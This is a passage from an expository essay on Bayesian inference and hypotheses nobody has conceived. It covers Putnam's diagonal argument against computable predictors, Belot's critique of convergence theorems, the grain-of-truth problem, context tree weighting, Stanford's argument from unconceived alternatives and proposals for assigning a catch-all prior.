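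An obvious remedy is to insist on a natural language. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls finding a formal definition of one the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest. One proposal is to accept only languages with a short translator to and from some standard language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that somebody then has to choose the standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad priors as a reason AIXI may never come to act optimally.

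### Putnam's diagonal argument

A practical reasoner needs a method of prediction that a computer can carry out. In a 1963 criticism of Carnap's inductive logic, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that any such method fails on some pattern that a computer could produce.

The proof constructs an infinite sequence that defeats a given method. If the method assigns a probability of 1/2 or more to the first bit being 1, the first bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Each later bit is chosen the same way, after the method has seen the earlier bits.

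Laplace's rule of succession is a good test case for this. After n bits, s of which are 1s, it assigns probability (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2) to the next bit being a 1.

| Bits so far | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The sequence alternates, and a child would soon see the pattern. But Laplace's rule never gives the bit that comes next a probability above 1/2, because it only counts 1s and ignores their order.

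Every computable prediction method fails on some computable sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by running the method and, at each step, choosing a bit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. The method therefore gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose the method averaged over hypotheses and gave this sequence a prior of 2⁻²⁰. By the dominance inequality, it would always give the first n bits a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, which is impossible once n reaches 21. The same argument rules out any other prior above zero, so the sequence's prior must be 0. Every computable Bayesian reasoner therefore breaks Cromwell's rule for at least one computable hypothesis. She can add the missing hypothesis to her average, but that creates a new method, which fails on another sequence.

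Solomonoff's average escapes Putnam's diagonal argument only because no computer can calculate it, so the sequence that would defeat it is not computable either. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) asks whether this really avoids the problem. Putnam had thought that scientists could do better than Carnap's formulas by proposing hypotheses over time and accepting the first one that fits all the data so far. If somebody proposes the true hypothesis, the scientists will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies, following Kevin Kelly and others, that this method needs an outside source of hypotheses. A Bayesian given the same hypotheses would do equally well, and if a computer generates them, it will miss some computable hypothesis.

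Sterkenburg also considers a more modest claim for Solomonoff's average, that it predicts about as well as any other method could. The claim holds if the methods are limited to ways of giving probabilities to whole sequences that a computer can approach from below, as it can the average itself. But predicting the next bit requires ratios of these probabilities, which a computer cannot approach from below. The class of methods would then have to include those whose answers a computer reaches only in the limit, with no way to calculate how close it has come. Putnam's construction also works within that class, so Solomonoff's average fails on some sequence that another method in the class would learn.

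Supporters of Solomonoff's approach have two standard defences: reasoners with different languages eventually agree, and computers can approximate the average. Neth shows that these defences can't be combined, because computable approximations can give zero probability to different sequences, and reasoners who use them may then never agree. Suppose one reasoner is certain that a coin is fair, while another thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair and that it always lands tails. After 20 tails, the first still gives the next tail a probability of 1/2, and the second is almost certain of it. More tails will only move them further apart on whether the coin is fair. The second reasoner gave such an unbroken run of tails a probability of about 1/2 from the start.

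The sequences in Putnam's proof are unlikely to arise naturally, but they could matter in a game against an opponent. For a sophisticated method, the only practical way to produce one may be to run the method itself, which few natural processes would do.

### Certain of success

Theorems about convergence to the truth often reassure Bayesians who worry that their priors are arbitrary. The theorems state that a Bayesian reasoner gives probability 1 to eventually reaching the truth about any question that the whole sequence of data would settle. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, thinks they should be an embarrassment. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

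Suppose a reasoner sees an endless sequence of bits, one at a time, and has to say whether it eventually settles down to repeating a single bit forever. No finite amount of data can answer this, because any opening can lead to either outcome. Belot calls a reasoner open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some further data would make her at least 50% confident that the sequence settles down, and other data would make her less than 50% confident.

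He then builds a sequence to fool her. It gives her zeros until she thinks it has probably settled, then irregular bits until she thinks it probably never will, then zeros again, and so on forever. The sequence never settles, but she keeps returning to the view that it probably has. A reasoner who is not open-minded avoids this only by making up her mind for good at some point, and then she is wrong about some of the sequences that could still follow. So every prior fails on infinitely many sequences.

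For open-minded priors, Belot proves that failure is typical in the following topological sense. If two people build a sequence by taking turns to add blocks of bits of any length, one of them can always make the reasoner keep changing her mind forever, whatever the other does. Yet the reasoner's own prior gives the set of sequences on which she fails a probability of zero. Belot accepts that every other method fails in the same way on this problem, but he objects that a Bayesian who has read the proof, and knows how many sequences would defeat her, must still be certain that she won't meet one.

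Bayesians could declare open-minded priors irrational, but Belot thinks this would be odd, and other problems would remain. He considers forecasters who give a probability of snow each day. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain that her probabilities will match the actual frequencies of snow in the long run, but on typical sequences of snowy and snowless days they don't.

Huttegger (2015) replies in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that the worry largely disappears if convergence means learning from a large but finite number of observations. He goes further in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), arguing that standard probability theory cannot express the possibility that a hypothesis will always be out of reach, and proposing a different kind of probability theory. *Pride and Probability* (2024) proves that success is topologically typical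 for several natural classes of problem, though not for some problems in more complex classes.

These replies make the charge less damaging to scientists, who seldom need to settle questions about infinite sequences. But a Bayesian's certainty that she will find the truth is still not evidence that her hypothesis space is wide enough, because she calculates that certainty from her own prior. Someone whose prior assigns the truth zero probability will be just as certain of finding it.

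### Reasoners inside the world they model

A reasoner who tries to include every hypothesis has a special difficulty if the world contains other reasoners like her, because some of her hypotheses must then describe those reasoners.

Suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly play a game in which each chooses heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each assumes that the other follows one of a few fixed patterns, so each player's best strategy is to work out which pattern it is and exploit it. But then neither follows a fixed pattern, so each has given the other's actual strategy a prior of zero. If Bob adds Ann's strategy to his list of hypotheses, his best strategy is to set traps for players who use it, and Ann's list doesn't include that strategy. Each addition to one player's list changes that player's best strategy, which may then be missing from the other's list.

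The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that two players learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each gives a probability above zero to the strategy the other actually follows. Their play then approaches an equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a set of strategies that is wide enough to be interesting and also contains each player's best response to beliefs about which strategy in the set the other follows.

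Solomonoff's hypothesis space does not solve the problem. It contains every computable opponent, but a player who responds perfectly to the average of these opponents is not computable, so neither of two such players is in the other's hypothesis space. Computable players face Putnam's problem instead. If Bob can run a copy of Ann's method, he can work out which side she expects and choose the other each time, which produces a sequence on which she fails.

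*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gets round this with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether another program, which may also use the oracle, will output 1 with more than a given probability. Normally such a device would lead to a contradiction, because a program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2 and then do the opposite. The reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes or no with equal chances, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

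With such an oracle, the best response to a suitable average over all oracle-using strategies is itself an oracle-using strategy, so every player has a grain of truth, even about opponents as powerful as she is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) improves the proofs and uses the same method to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

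The solution is partial because no computer can be a reflective oracle. A computer could at best give answers that eventually stop changing, without any sign of when they have stopped, and a real player would have to act before then.

### An average that a computer can calculate

Computers can calculate an exact average if the hypothesis space is small enough or has the right structure. A good example is context tree weighting, a data compression algorithm that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995. Rathmanner and Hutter recommend it as an efficient approximation to Solomonoff's average.

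Each hypothesis in this average is a tree that specifies how many of the preceding bits to use when predicting the next one. In the simplest tree, as in Laplace's rule, the probability of a 1 doesn't depend on the preceding bits. Another tree might use only the last bit if it was a 1, but the last two bits if it was a 0. That tree has three possible situations, or contexts, each with a fixed but unknown probability that the next bit is a 1. The algorithm learns this probability from the bits that followed the same context before.

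The number of trees grows very fast with the maximum depth, which is the furthest back that any tree can look. At depth 0 there is one tree. At any greater maximum depth, a tree either ignores the past or splits on the last bit and attaches a shallower tree to each side, so the number of trees is one more than the square of the number at the previous depth. This gives 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 trees at depths 1 to 5.

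The algorithm gives each tree a prior that falls with the number of bits needed to describe it. For each context, it calculates two probabilities for the bits that followed, one assuming the tree stops there and the other assuming it looks one bit further back. The second probability is the product of the results for the two longer contexts. The average of the two probabilities is the context's result. The result for the empty context, which ignores the past, is exactly the weighted sum over all 458,330 trees.

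This works for the same reason that (a + b) × (c + d) gives the sum of four products with only one multiplication. The algorithm doesn't have to visit the trees one by one. A new bit changes the results only for contexts that match the latest bits. At depth 5 there are six of these, from the empty context to the last five bits, and each needs a few arithmetic operations.

The guarantee from dominance applies here too, provided that one of the trees is true. The simplest tree has a prior of 1/2 and the largest has a prior of 2⁻³¹, so not knowing the right tree adds at most about 21.5 to the sum of ln(1/p). Learning the probabilities within each context adds a further amount that grows slowly with the length of the data.

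A sequence that repeats six zeros and a one shows how easily this condition can fail. When the last five bits are zeros, the next bit may be the sixth zero or the one, and a tree of depth 5 cannot distinguish the two cases. The average gives about 50% to each, however many times the pattern repeats. Nearly all of the posterior ends up on trees that treat the next bit as a fair coin toss. Their high posteriors do not reveal that the right tree is missing, because they are calculated relative only to the trees in the average.

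Increasing the depth to 6 fixes this case and raises the number of trees to about 210 billion, although the algorithm updates only one more context for each bit. It still could not fully predict a repeating pattern of seven zeros and a one. No depth is enough for a sequence that has a 1 at every prime-numbered position and 0s elsewhere, because the next bit depends on its position and not on the last few bits.

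Carnap and Putnam disagreed about this sequence. Putnam proposed it as a law that scientists could establish if it were true, and held that an account of their reasoning should be able to establish it too. Carnap replied that no physicist would take a law about prime numbers seriously. He would consider only what he called laws of finite span, in which, as in the trees, each item depends on a fixed number of items before it.

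## The historical argument that scientists miss serious alternatives

Carnap was content to leave out laws that no physicist would take seriously. Brewster's dark lines are a harder case, because physicists accepted the missing explanation once somebody worked it out. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly missed hypotheses of this kind and are probably missing some now. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives and develops it most fully in his 2006 book, *Exceeding Our Grasp*.

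In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford (2006) counts an overlooked alternative only if the evidence available at the time supported it well and it was serious enough for scientists to accept it later. He is not worried that a powerful demon might be deceiving everyone, since that possibility threatens every belief equally. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), he had already argued that general recipes for inventing a rival to any theory only bring back old philosophical puzzles of that sort.

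### Stanford's argument

1. Scientists support many theories about things they cannot observe directly by eliminating rivals. They compare the explanations they have thought of and accept the one that survives.
2. This method is reliable only if they have thought of every serious explanation.
3. In the past, scientists repeatedly accepted a theory when it had a serious rival that nobody had thought of.
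4. Today's scientists are no better at thinking of rivals than their predecessors were.
5. Today's theories therefore probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of, and surviving elimination is not a good reason to believe them.

Stanford argues against scientific realism, the view that the best scientific theories are approximately true, including what they imply about things nobody can observe. He thinks scientists can keep using their theories to make predictions and to intervene in the world without believing everything in them. He is most doubtful about theories of what he calls remote parts of nature, where things are too small, too far away or too long ago for people to perceive.

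Most of the dispute is about steps 3 and 4. Stanford's entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (named after the university), illustrates step 3 with the history of mechanics. In his account, the evidence people had when they accepted Aristotle's mechanics also strongly supported Descartes's, which nobody had yet conceived. He says the same was true when Newton's mechanics replaced Descartes's and when modern physics replaced Newton's.

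### Three theories of heredity

Stanford's main case is the nineteenth-century search for an explanation of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed the hypothesis of pangenesis, according to which every cell in the body throws off tiny particles, or gemmules. These circulate, multiply by dividing and collect in the eggs and sperm, and then direct growth in the offspring. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, describe how much this explained. On this hypothesis, children resemble their parents because they have their parents' gemmules, some animals can regrow a limb because gemmules gather at the wound, and traits can skip generations because gemmules can lie dormant.

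In this theory, the parent's body produces the child's. Darwin did not conceive of the alternative that parent and child resemble each other because the same hereditary material produced both, much as two copies of a book look alike because they were printed from the same plates. Modern genetics is a theory of this kind. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton put such a theory to him, and Darwin still did not see it as a serious competitor.

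Galton also overlooked some alternatives. He used "stirp" for all the germs in a newly fertilised egg, in a passage that Pearson quotes in *Life of Francis Galton*. In his theory, a few of the germs develop into the cells of the body, and the rest stay latent and pass to the next generation. Galton took for granted that a hereditary element turns into the part of the body it determines, and that its effect does not depend on its surroundings. Classical genetics later rejected both assumptions.

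The German biologist August Weismann wanted to explain how one fertilised egg gives rise to skin, muscle and nerve. He concluded that the hereditary material, which he called germ-plasm, must split unequally as the embryo grows, so that each cell gets only the elements for its own type and then uses them up. Stanford argues that Weismann could not imagine a cell using its germ-plasm repeatedly. In fact, nearly every cell has a complete set of genes, and skin and nerve cells differ because they use different genes.

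Stanford's case against Darwin is not quite as clear as he makes it. A younger biologist who spent more than five years on pangenesis experiments later wrote that Darwin had considered an unbroken line of hereditary material as a possible alternative and wanted to rule it out by experiment. Darwin also counted the inheritance of changes acquired during life among the facts to be explained, and gemmules explained it more easily than a common source for parent and child did.

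### Earlier versions of the worry

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in the nineteenth century that accounting for all the known facts does not make a hypothesis probably true. Two conflicting hypotheses may both account for them, and there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

The French physicist Pierre Duhem applied the same thought to experiments that seem to decide between two theories. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault's experiment favoured the wave theory. Duhem pointed out that if one of two contradictory theorems in geometry is false, the other must be true, but that two hypotheses in physics never exhaust the possibilities. Light might be neither particles nor waves. Even if Foucault's result had ruled out the particle theory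 completely, the remaining probability would still have been divided between the wave theory and the catch-all.

The philosopher Lawrence Sklar asked in the title of a 1981 paper whether unborn hypotheses have rights. He called it a transient predicament when the evidence so far supports several theories about equally well but future evidence could distinguish between them. Stanford adds that this predicament recurs, because after later evidence settles one choice, scientists face the next without having thought of another serious rival.

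In 1989, Bas van Fraassen applied this worry to inference to the best explanation, in which scientists rank the hypotheses they have thought of by how well they explain the evidence and conclude that the top one is probably true. But ranking only compares the hypotheses with one another, so the top one may be the best of a bad lot. To conclude that it is probably true, scientists must also believe that the truth is probably among the hypotheses they thought of, and van Fraassen saw no good grounds for that belief.

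Peter Lipton replied in 1993 that scientists rank hypotheses using background theories, and can rank them well only if those theories are mostly true. Since scientists also chose the background theories by ranking, anyone who accepts that they rank well must accept that some of the theories they ranked first are true. This is a good reply to someone who doubts every top-ranked theory, but it is weaker when applied to a new question, because scientists can know enough to rank five answers correctly and still not have thought of the sixth. Van Fraassen's argument leaves open how often that happens, and Stanford uses historical cases to argue that it happens a lot.

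### Counting theorists instead of theories

The best-known historical argument against realism is the pessimistic induction, which philosophers usually trace to a 1981 paper by Larry Laudan. He listed theories that were once successful but that scientists now think are false, such as the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston and the theory that heat is a fluid. If so many successful theories were false, today's successful theories probably are too.

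Realists can reply that today's best theories make far more precise predictions than the phlogiston theory did, so they belong in a different class. Stanford designed his argument to avoid this reply by generalising over scientists instead of theories. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) finds it much less plausible that today's scientists are more creative than their most ingenious predecessors, however much better their theories are.

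The two arguments also rest on different episodes. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. Their belief in fixed continents belongs on a list of discarded theories, but the better theory had been available for half a century. A Bayesian geologist who gave it a small prior could have come to accept it by conditionalising on the evidence. In Stanford's episodes, the better theory had no prior of its own, and conditionalisation could not have supplied one.

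### The threat in Bayesian terms

Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, uses Bayes' theorem to restate the problem. Scientists want experiments that can make even a doubtful theory probable. An experiment can do this only if its result was very improbable under the theory's denial, which includes the catch-all.

One of Rowbottom's examples comes from 1818, when Siméon Poisson showed that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow. This seemed absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it.

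Suppose that a physicist had given Fresnel's theory a prior of 0.1 and thought the spot certain if the theory was true and 1% likely if it was false. Arago's discovery should then have raised the theory's probability to 0.92. But James Clerk Maxwell's later electromagnetic theory of light also predicts the spot. If the unconceived theories that predict it deserved a combined prior of 0.2, and the spot was 1% likely on all the other alternatives, Fresnel's theory should have risen only to 0.33. The physicist's estimate that the spot was 1% likely on the whole catch-all was much too low, and he could not have discovered this by calculating.

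Rowbottom asks realists what makes them confident that their own estimates would survive if they could see all the missing theories. His challenge doesn't rely on an induction from past failures to present ones. Some realists refuse to address this question. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's answer was "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". That is a sensible policy towards far-fetched possibilities, but a supporter of Fresnel could have given the same answer in 1818.

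Scientists can also fail to think of models, the simplified descriptions of particular systems that they usually need to get predictions from a theory. Newton's theory of gravity explained so much about the tides that eighteenth-century British scientists saw little point in studying them further. But predicting the tides in real seas depended on types of wave that nobody had yet described, and physicists needed more than a century to find out what Newtonian mechanics could predict in general.

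This affects even Salmon's ratio, which compares two theories and leaves out the catch-all. If scientists lack the model that would connect a theory to the evidence, they may give the theory a likelihood close to 0 even though it implies that evidence. They will then rank the two theories in the wrong order, even if one of them is true.

Rowbottom extends the point to experiments. Researchers could have run blind trials, in which participants do not know which treatment they are getting, centuries before the first recorded one, which Louis XVI's commissioners ran in the late eighteenth century to investigate animal magnetism. He also extends it to observations. In his imaginary case, archaeologists who have never heard of rabbits find ancient murals and take the animals in them for ducks, until somebody discovers a preserved rabbit and proposes that the murals show rabbits.

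### Whether the historical cases are typical

Three theories of heredity are a small sample of the history of science. Votsis, a philosopher who reviewed *Exceeding Our Grasp*, also objects that they were poor theories by realist standards. They offered explanations but made few testable predictions. The best candidate was Weismann's prediction that egg and sperm cells receive half of the parent cell's hereditary material, and another biologist had already observed something similar.

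Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, accuses Stanford of choosing only cases that suit him. Lyons, in *A Historically Informed Modus Ponens Against Scientific Realism*, also criticizes the argument and its evidence, but wants to repair the argument. Stanford accepts that history can provide only fallible evidence. His examples from mechanics help a little, since Newton's theory had enormous predictive success, but they are not a random sample either.

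Novick and Scholl accept that Darwin overlooked a serious alternative, but object that other biologists never accepted pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes agreed that it explained the facts better than earlier attempts, but complained that every part of it was an inference. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino made a similar complaint. Both wanted independent evidence that gemmules existed and could do what Darwin needed them to do. Novick and Scholl call this demand the *vera causa* (Latin for "true cause") ideal, and argue that biologists have largely followed it.

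Twentieth-century genetics shows what meeting the demand involves. In fruit flies, a mother's two X chromosomes occasionally fail to separate, so some of her eggs have both and others have neither. Calvin Bridges showed that daughters who received both of their mother's X chromosomes had her eye colour, while sons whose only X chromosome came from their father had his. The eggs came from the same parents and differed in that one chromosome, so it had to carry the difference in eye colour.

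In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues extracted DNA from a dangerous strain of bacteria and used it to make a harmless strain develop the same protective capsule, which its descendants inherited. Sceptics suspected that traces of protein were responsible. The extract still worked when the researchers reduced its protein content to at most 0.02%, and it stopped working when they added an enzyme that destroys DNA but not protein. One critic suggested that the DNA might merely have been protecting an active protein. This explanation remained possible, but it required a protein with properties that nobody had ever seen, and biologists could design experiments to look for it.

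In Bayesian terms, experiments like these reduce the likelihood of the catch-all. There may be many unconceived explanations of why children resemble their parents, but few would lead anyone to expect that a nearly pure extract of DNA could permanently change a strain of bacteria, and that it would lose this ability when the DNA was destroyed.

Novick and Scholl claim this security only for modest conclusions, such as that DNA can produce heritable differences. Biologists who presumed that DNA was the only basis of heredity faced Stanford's problem, and later work suggests that chemical marks attached to DNA also play a part. The objection therefore considerably narrows Stanford's conclusion in experimental biology, but it is weaker for theories about things that nobody can isolate or change.

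### Whether today's scientists search better

Step 4 of Stanford's argument compares individual minds. Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that a community can have abilities that none of its members has. He argues that elimination works well when there are enough scientists, with good communication and the right incentives, and today's communities are far larger and better connected than those of Darwin's time.

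Stanford replies that realists need today's scientific communities to be not just better at finding rival theories, but so good at it that hardly any serious ones are left to find. He also argues that scientists have become more conservative. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, many were gentlemen of independent means who could pursue any idea they liked. Professional scientists then came to depend on their colleagues' good opinion for a living. After the Second World War, they increasingly had to persuade a panel of experts to approve each project in advance, and many young researchers worked on other people's ideas in large projects.

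He gives figures for the last of these changes. At the US National Institutes of Health, the median age at which researchers with a PhD first led their own grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 won more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 and fewer than 17% in 2003. He also cites an experiment in which reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments above studies of unorthodox ones with equally strong evidence.

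These findings are good evidence that funders and reviewers are cautious, but weaker evidence that scientists now conceive of fewer alternatives. Nobody in this debate has counted the alternatives, and a cautious system with a million researchers may still produce more of them than a free one with a few thousand. Stanford admits that it is hard to weigh the changes he describes against the ones Godfrey-Smith emphasises, but he thinks the complaints of scientists and grant administrators favour his view.

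Ludwig Fahrbach objected in 2011 that at least 80% of all scientific work dates from after 1950, and that nearly all the most successful theories have been stable since then. Most of the standard examples of abandoned theories come from before 1950. K. Brad Wray replied that earlier generations could have made the same argument. If scientific output doubles every 20 years, seven-eighths of all the work ever done is always less than 60 years old. A physicist in 1900 could have used the same argument to defend Newtonian mechanics, a few years before relativity and quantum theory replaced it.

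A theory's stability can still be some evidence that it has no serious rivals. Dellsén concludes in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that whether the absence of known rivals is evidence that there are none depends on how scientific communities work and how long the theory has been around. A failed search is evidence against a rival only to the extent that the searchers would probably have found one if it existed. Sixty years without a rival are much stronger evidence if many capable people were trying to replace the theory than if anyone who tried would have lost their funding. Fahrbach's argument therefore depends on whether Stanford is right about conservatism, and the answer may well differ between fields.

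### Whether rivals share the parts that matter

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, grants that scientists regularly fail to conceive of the theories that will replace theirs. He thinks this adds nothing new to the debate about realism, because realists' existing reply to the pessimistic induction works equally well here. They reply that a theory can be false as a whole while parts of it are true, and that a better theory will keep those parts.

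For example, physicists later gave up the invisible ether, but Maxwell's theory kept Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects and lets through. In the bright spot calculation above, Fresnel's complete theory had a probability of only 0.33. But suppose all the unconceived theories that predict the spot also contain his equations. The equations are then true if Fresnel's theory or any of the others is true, and their probability is about 0.98.

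A missing hypothesis undermines a claim much less if it agrees with the known hypotheses on that claim. The doctor from the earlier example could treat a patient confidently without being sure of the disease if every disease that might cause the symptoms, known or unknown, responded to the same drug. But she would have to know this about diseases that nobody has identified.

Stanford raises the same problem for realists. Physicists can easily say which parts of Fresnel's theory survived because they know what replaced it. But deciding what to believe today requires predicting which parts of current theories will survive, and scientists have been bad at this. Nineteenth-century wave theorists considered the ether one of the safest parts of their theory because they thought a wave needed something to travel in.

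Chakravartty answers that realists should believe in the properties that scientists understand well enough to manipulate systematically. Physicists in the early twentieth century held very different theories of the electron, but they all believed that it had a negative charge, and they could use that charge to control its behaviour. Nobody could do anything similar with the ether or gemmules. He adds that belief should come in degrees, so realists never had reason to be very confident in Darwin's, Galton's or Weismann's theories.

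This criterion is usable and would have given the right answer about the ether. But philosophers proposed it after they knew which theories had failed, so its success with those cases is a weak test. It also leaves out a lot of what scientists want to know, because nobody can manipulate the early universe or the ancestors of extinct animals. Scientists who study those still depend on having thought of the right hypothesis.

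## How probable is "none of the above"?

The doctor in the earlier example gave 0.1 to the possibility that her patient had an unrecognised disease, and the probability of disease A after the rash depends heavily on that figure. Suppose unrecognised diseases cause the rash 2% of the time, as often as disease A does. The probability of disease A is then 0.79. If she had given unrecognised diseases 0.01 and split the rest equally between A and B, it would be 0.93. If she had given them 0.3, it would be 0.52.

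In 1970 the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony argued that experience offers some guidance. The hypotheses that serious scientists propose sometimes succeed, so their probabilities should be clearly above zero. But science is difficult and often frustrating, so those probabilities should also be fairly low, which leaves a large share for the catch-all. Shimony declined to say how large. As Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) report in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, he suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior. He preferred to calculate probabilities within a single investigation, only among the hypotheses under study.

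### Drawing on a reservoir

In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), the philosopher John Earman considered using the catch-all as a reservoir of probability for theories that nobody has thought of yet. When somebody proposes a new theory, the reasoner "shaves off" part of the catch-all's probability and assigns it to that theory. The older theories keep the probabilities they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describe the same step in medicine, where a disease that doctors have just discovered becomes an explicit hypothesis about the cause of a patient's symptoms.

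Earman was dissatisfied with this proposal, partly because it would give later theories smaller and smaller priors. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 0.05, the second 0.025, and the tenth about 0.0001. The tenth starts out 512 times less probable than the first only because somebody thought of it later.

Taking a smaller fraction each time slows the decline but does not prevent it. If every new hypothesis had to receive at least 0.01, a reservoir of 0.1 would be empty after at most ten. Solomonoff's prior also has to give ever smaller shares to most of its hypotheses, since there are infinitely many. But those shares depend on program length, with shorter programs getting more, so a simple theory discovered late still gets a large prior.

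Small shares of probability do little harm when the evidence is strong. The 500 coin tosses in Salmon's comparison favoured one hypothesis by 27 million to one, which would easily make up for a 512-fold handicap. Small shares matter more in fields such as palaeontology, where new evidence may be rare and a theory's starting probability can decide its standing for decades. Earman also doubted that shaving off describes scientific revolutions, in which the new theory changes the terms of the discussion.

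### The argument that no number has a basis

The catch-all hypothesis needs a prior probability, and many philosophers think that nothing could justify one. Salmon did not count the catch-all as a genuine hypothesis. Richard Bradley asks on what basis anyone could choose its probability, given that nobody knows anything about the possibilities it contains. Wenmackers and Romeijn add that scientists usually set a theory's prior by comparing its content with that of other theories, and the catch-all has no content to compare.

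They conclude that the catch-all's prior should stay indefinite. In one version of their proposal, the catch-all gets a prior τ, an unknown number between 0 and 1, and the explicit hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. The catch-all's likelihood is also unknown. This represents the doctor's ignorance accurately, but she can still only compare A with B, so she has the same difficulty as with Salmon's ratio when she must decide whether to prescribe a drug.

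In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that people can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to spell out its content. She therefore rejects a step in the case against giving the catch-all a definite probability, the inference that because nobody can spell out the catch-all's content, nobody can tell how it relates to the evidence.

In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and considers whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, "something else" may well be the most probable answer, and the recipient can judge this without being able to name any other genre. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many admired theories later failed has reason to think that nobody has formulated the right theory.

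De Canson also denies that explicit hypotheses are always easier to judge. She imagines a physicist telling her that supersymmetry and quantum gravity are the two leading candidates for a fundamental theory. Without training in physics, she would understand neither name any better than "something else". Similarly, a person who has never discussed books with the friend may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than poems. If Bayesians had to exclude propositions whose probabilities are hard to estimate, they would have to exclude many of the ones they care about most.

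These are good replies to the claim that the catch-all is different in kind, but they are less useful to someone who needs a number. The friend's taste makes "something else" likely, but whether its probability should be 0.6 or 0.9 depends on how often the friend has given such books before. The examples also concern the probability of the catch-all, but Salmon's main complaint was about its likelihood, the x in the doctor's calculation.

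The same approach can sometimes give a rough figure for x. Suppose a hospital has records of 500 patients whom nobody could diagnose, and ten of them had the rash. That would suggest a value of about 0.02, the one used at the start of this section. Some of those patients had known diseases that their doctors missed, but the records are still evidence about hypotheses that nobody has formulated. Nineteenth-century physicists had no similar records for estimating how often unknown theories of light would predict dark lines in a spectrum.

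### Rules that generate hypotheses

A reasoner can also avoid choosing the catch-all's probability directly. *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories* (Henderson, Goodman and colleagues, 2010) arranges hypotheses in levels. A general theory at the upper level contains instructions for building specific theories at the lower level, and these instructions fix the prior probability of each specific theory, including those nobody has built yet.

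In curve fitting, for example, the general theory might be that two quantities are related by a straight line, with a probability distribution over its slope and intercept. The likelihood of the general theory is the average of the likelihoods of all the lines it allows, weighted by their priors, so it has a definite value even though nobody has considered most of the lines individually.

Their main example is about disease. The general theory sorts variables into behaviours, diseases and symptoms. It allows behaviours to cause diseases and diseases to cause symptoms, but no other direct links. It also assigns a probability to each possible number of diseases, with larger numbers less probable, and a fixed probability to each permitted link.

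Suppose researchers know of three diseases and find that factory workers often have chest pain. The general theory rules out a direct link from factory work to chest pain. The researchers could link the two through a known disease, but that might predict other correlations that the data contradict. In that case, the best remaining explanation is a fourth disease that nobody has described, and the general theory already gives it a prior probability.

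Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of there being N diseases is proportional to 1/N², and that each permitted link has a probability of 0.2. The researchers are considering five behaviours and six symptoms. We can then compare the three-disease network with the same network plus a fourth disease that has one cause and one symptom.

- The change from three diseases to four multiplies the prior by 9/16, or about 0.56.
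- The new disease has one link to a behaviour and lacks four, which multiplies the prior by 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.082.
- It has one link to a symptom and lacks five, which multiplies the prior by 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.066.

The larger network's prior is therefore about 0.003 times the smaller one's. If the data are 10,000 times as probable on the larger network, its posterior is about 30 times the smaller one's.

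The same rule also gives the probability of the catch-all. With 1/N², the probability that there are more than three diseases is about 17%. With 1/N³, it is about 3%. The researchers still have to choose between these rules, but they can use evidence, for example by checking which rule best fits the number of diseases found in other branches of medicine.

The figure covers only diseases that fit the scheme. If lifting heavy loads caused chest pain directly, without any disease, the correct network would have a prior of zero, and the researchers would wrongly infer a fourth disease. Henderson and colleagues accept this limit. They claim to model only what Earman calls weak revolutions, in which the new theory was already implicit in the space of possibilities, and not strong ones, in which it was absent. They doubt that purely strong revolutions are common, because earlier frameworks usually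 guide even dramatic changes in science.

That doubt is reasonable for a lot of everyday research, but it is less reassuring about Brewster's dark lines. A scheme that built every theory of light out of waves in an ether or streams of particles would never have produced the atomic physics that explained the lines, however long it ran.

### Estimating the unseen from what has been seen

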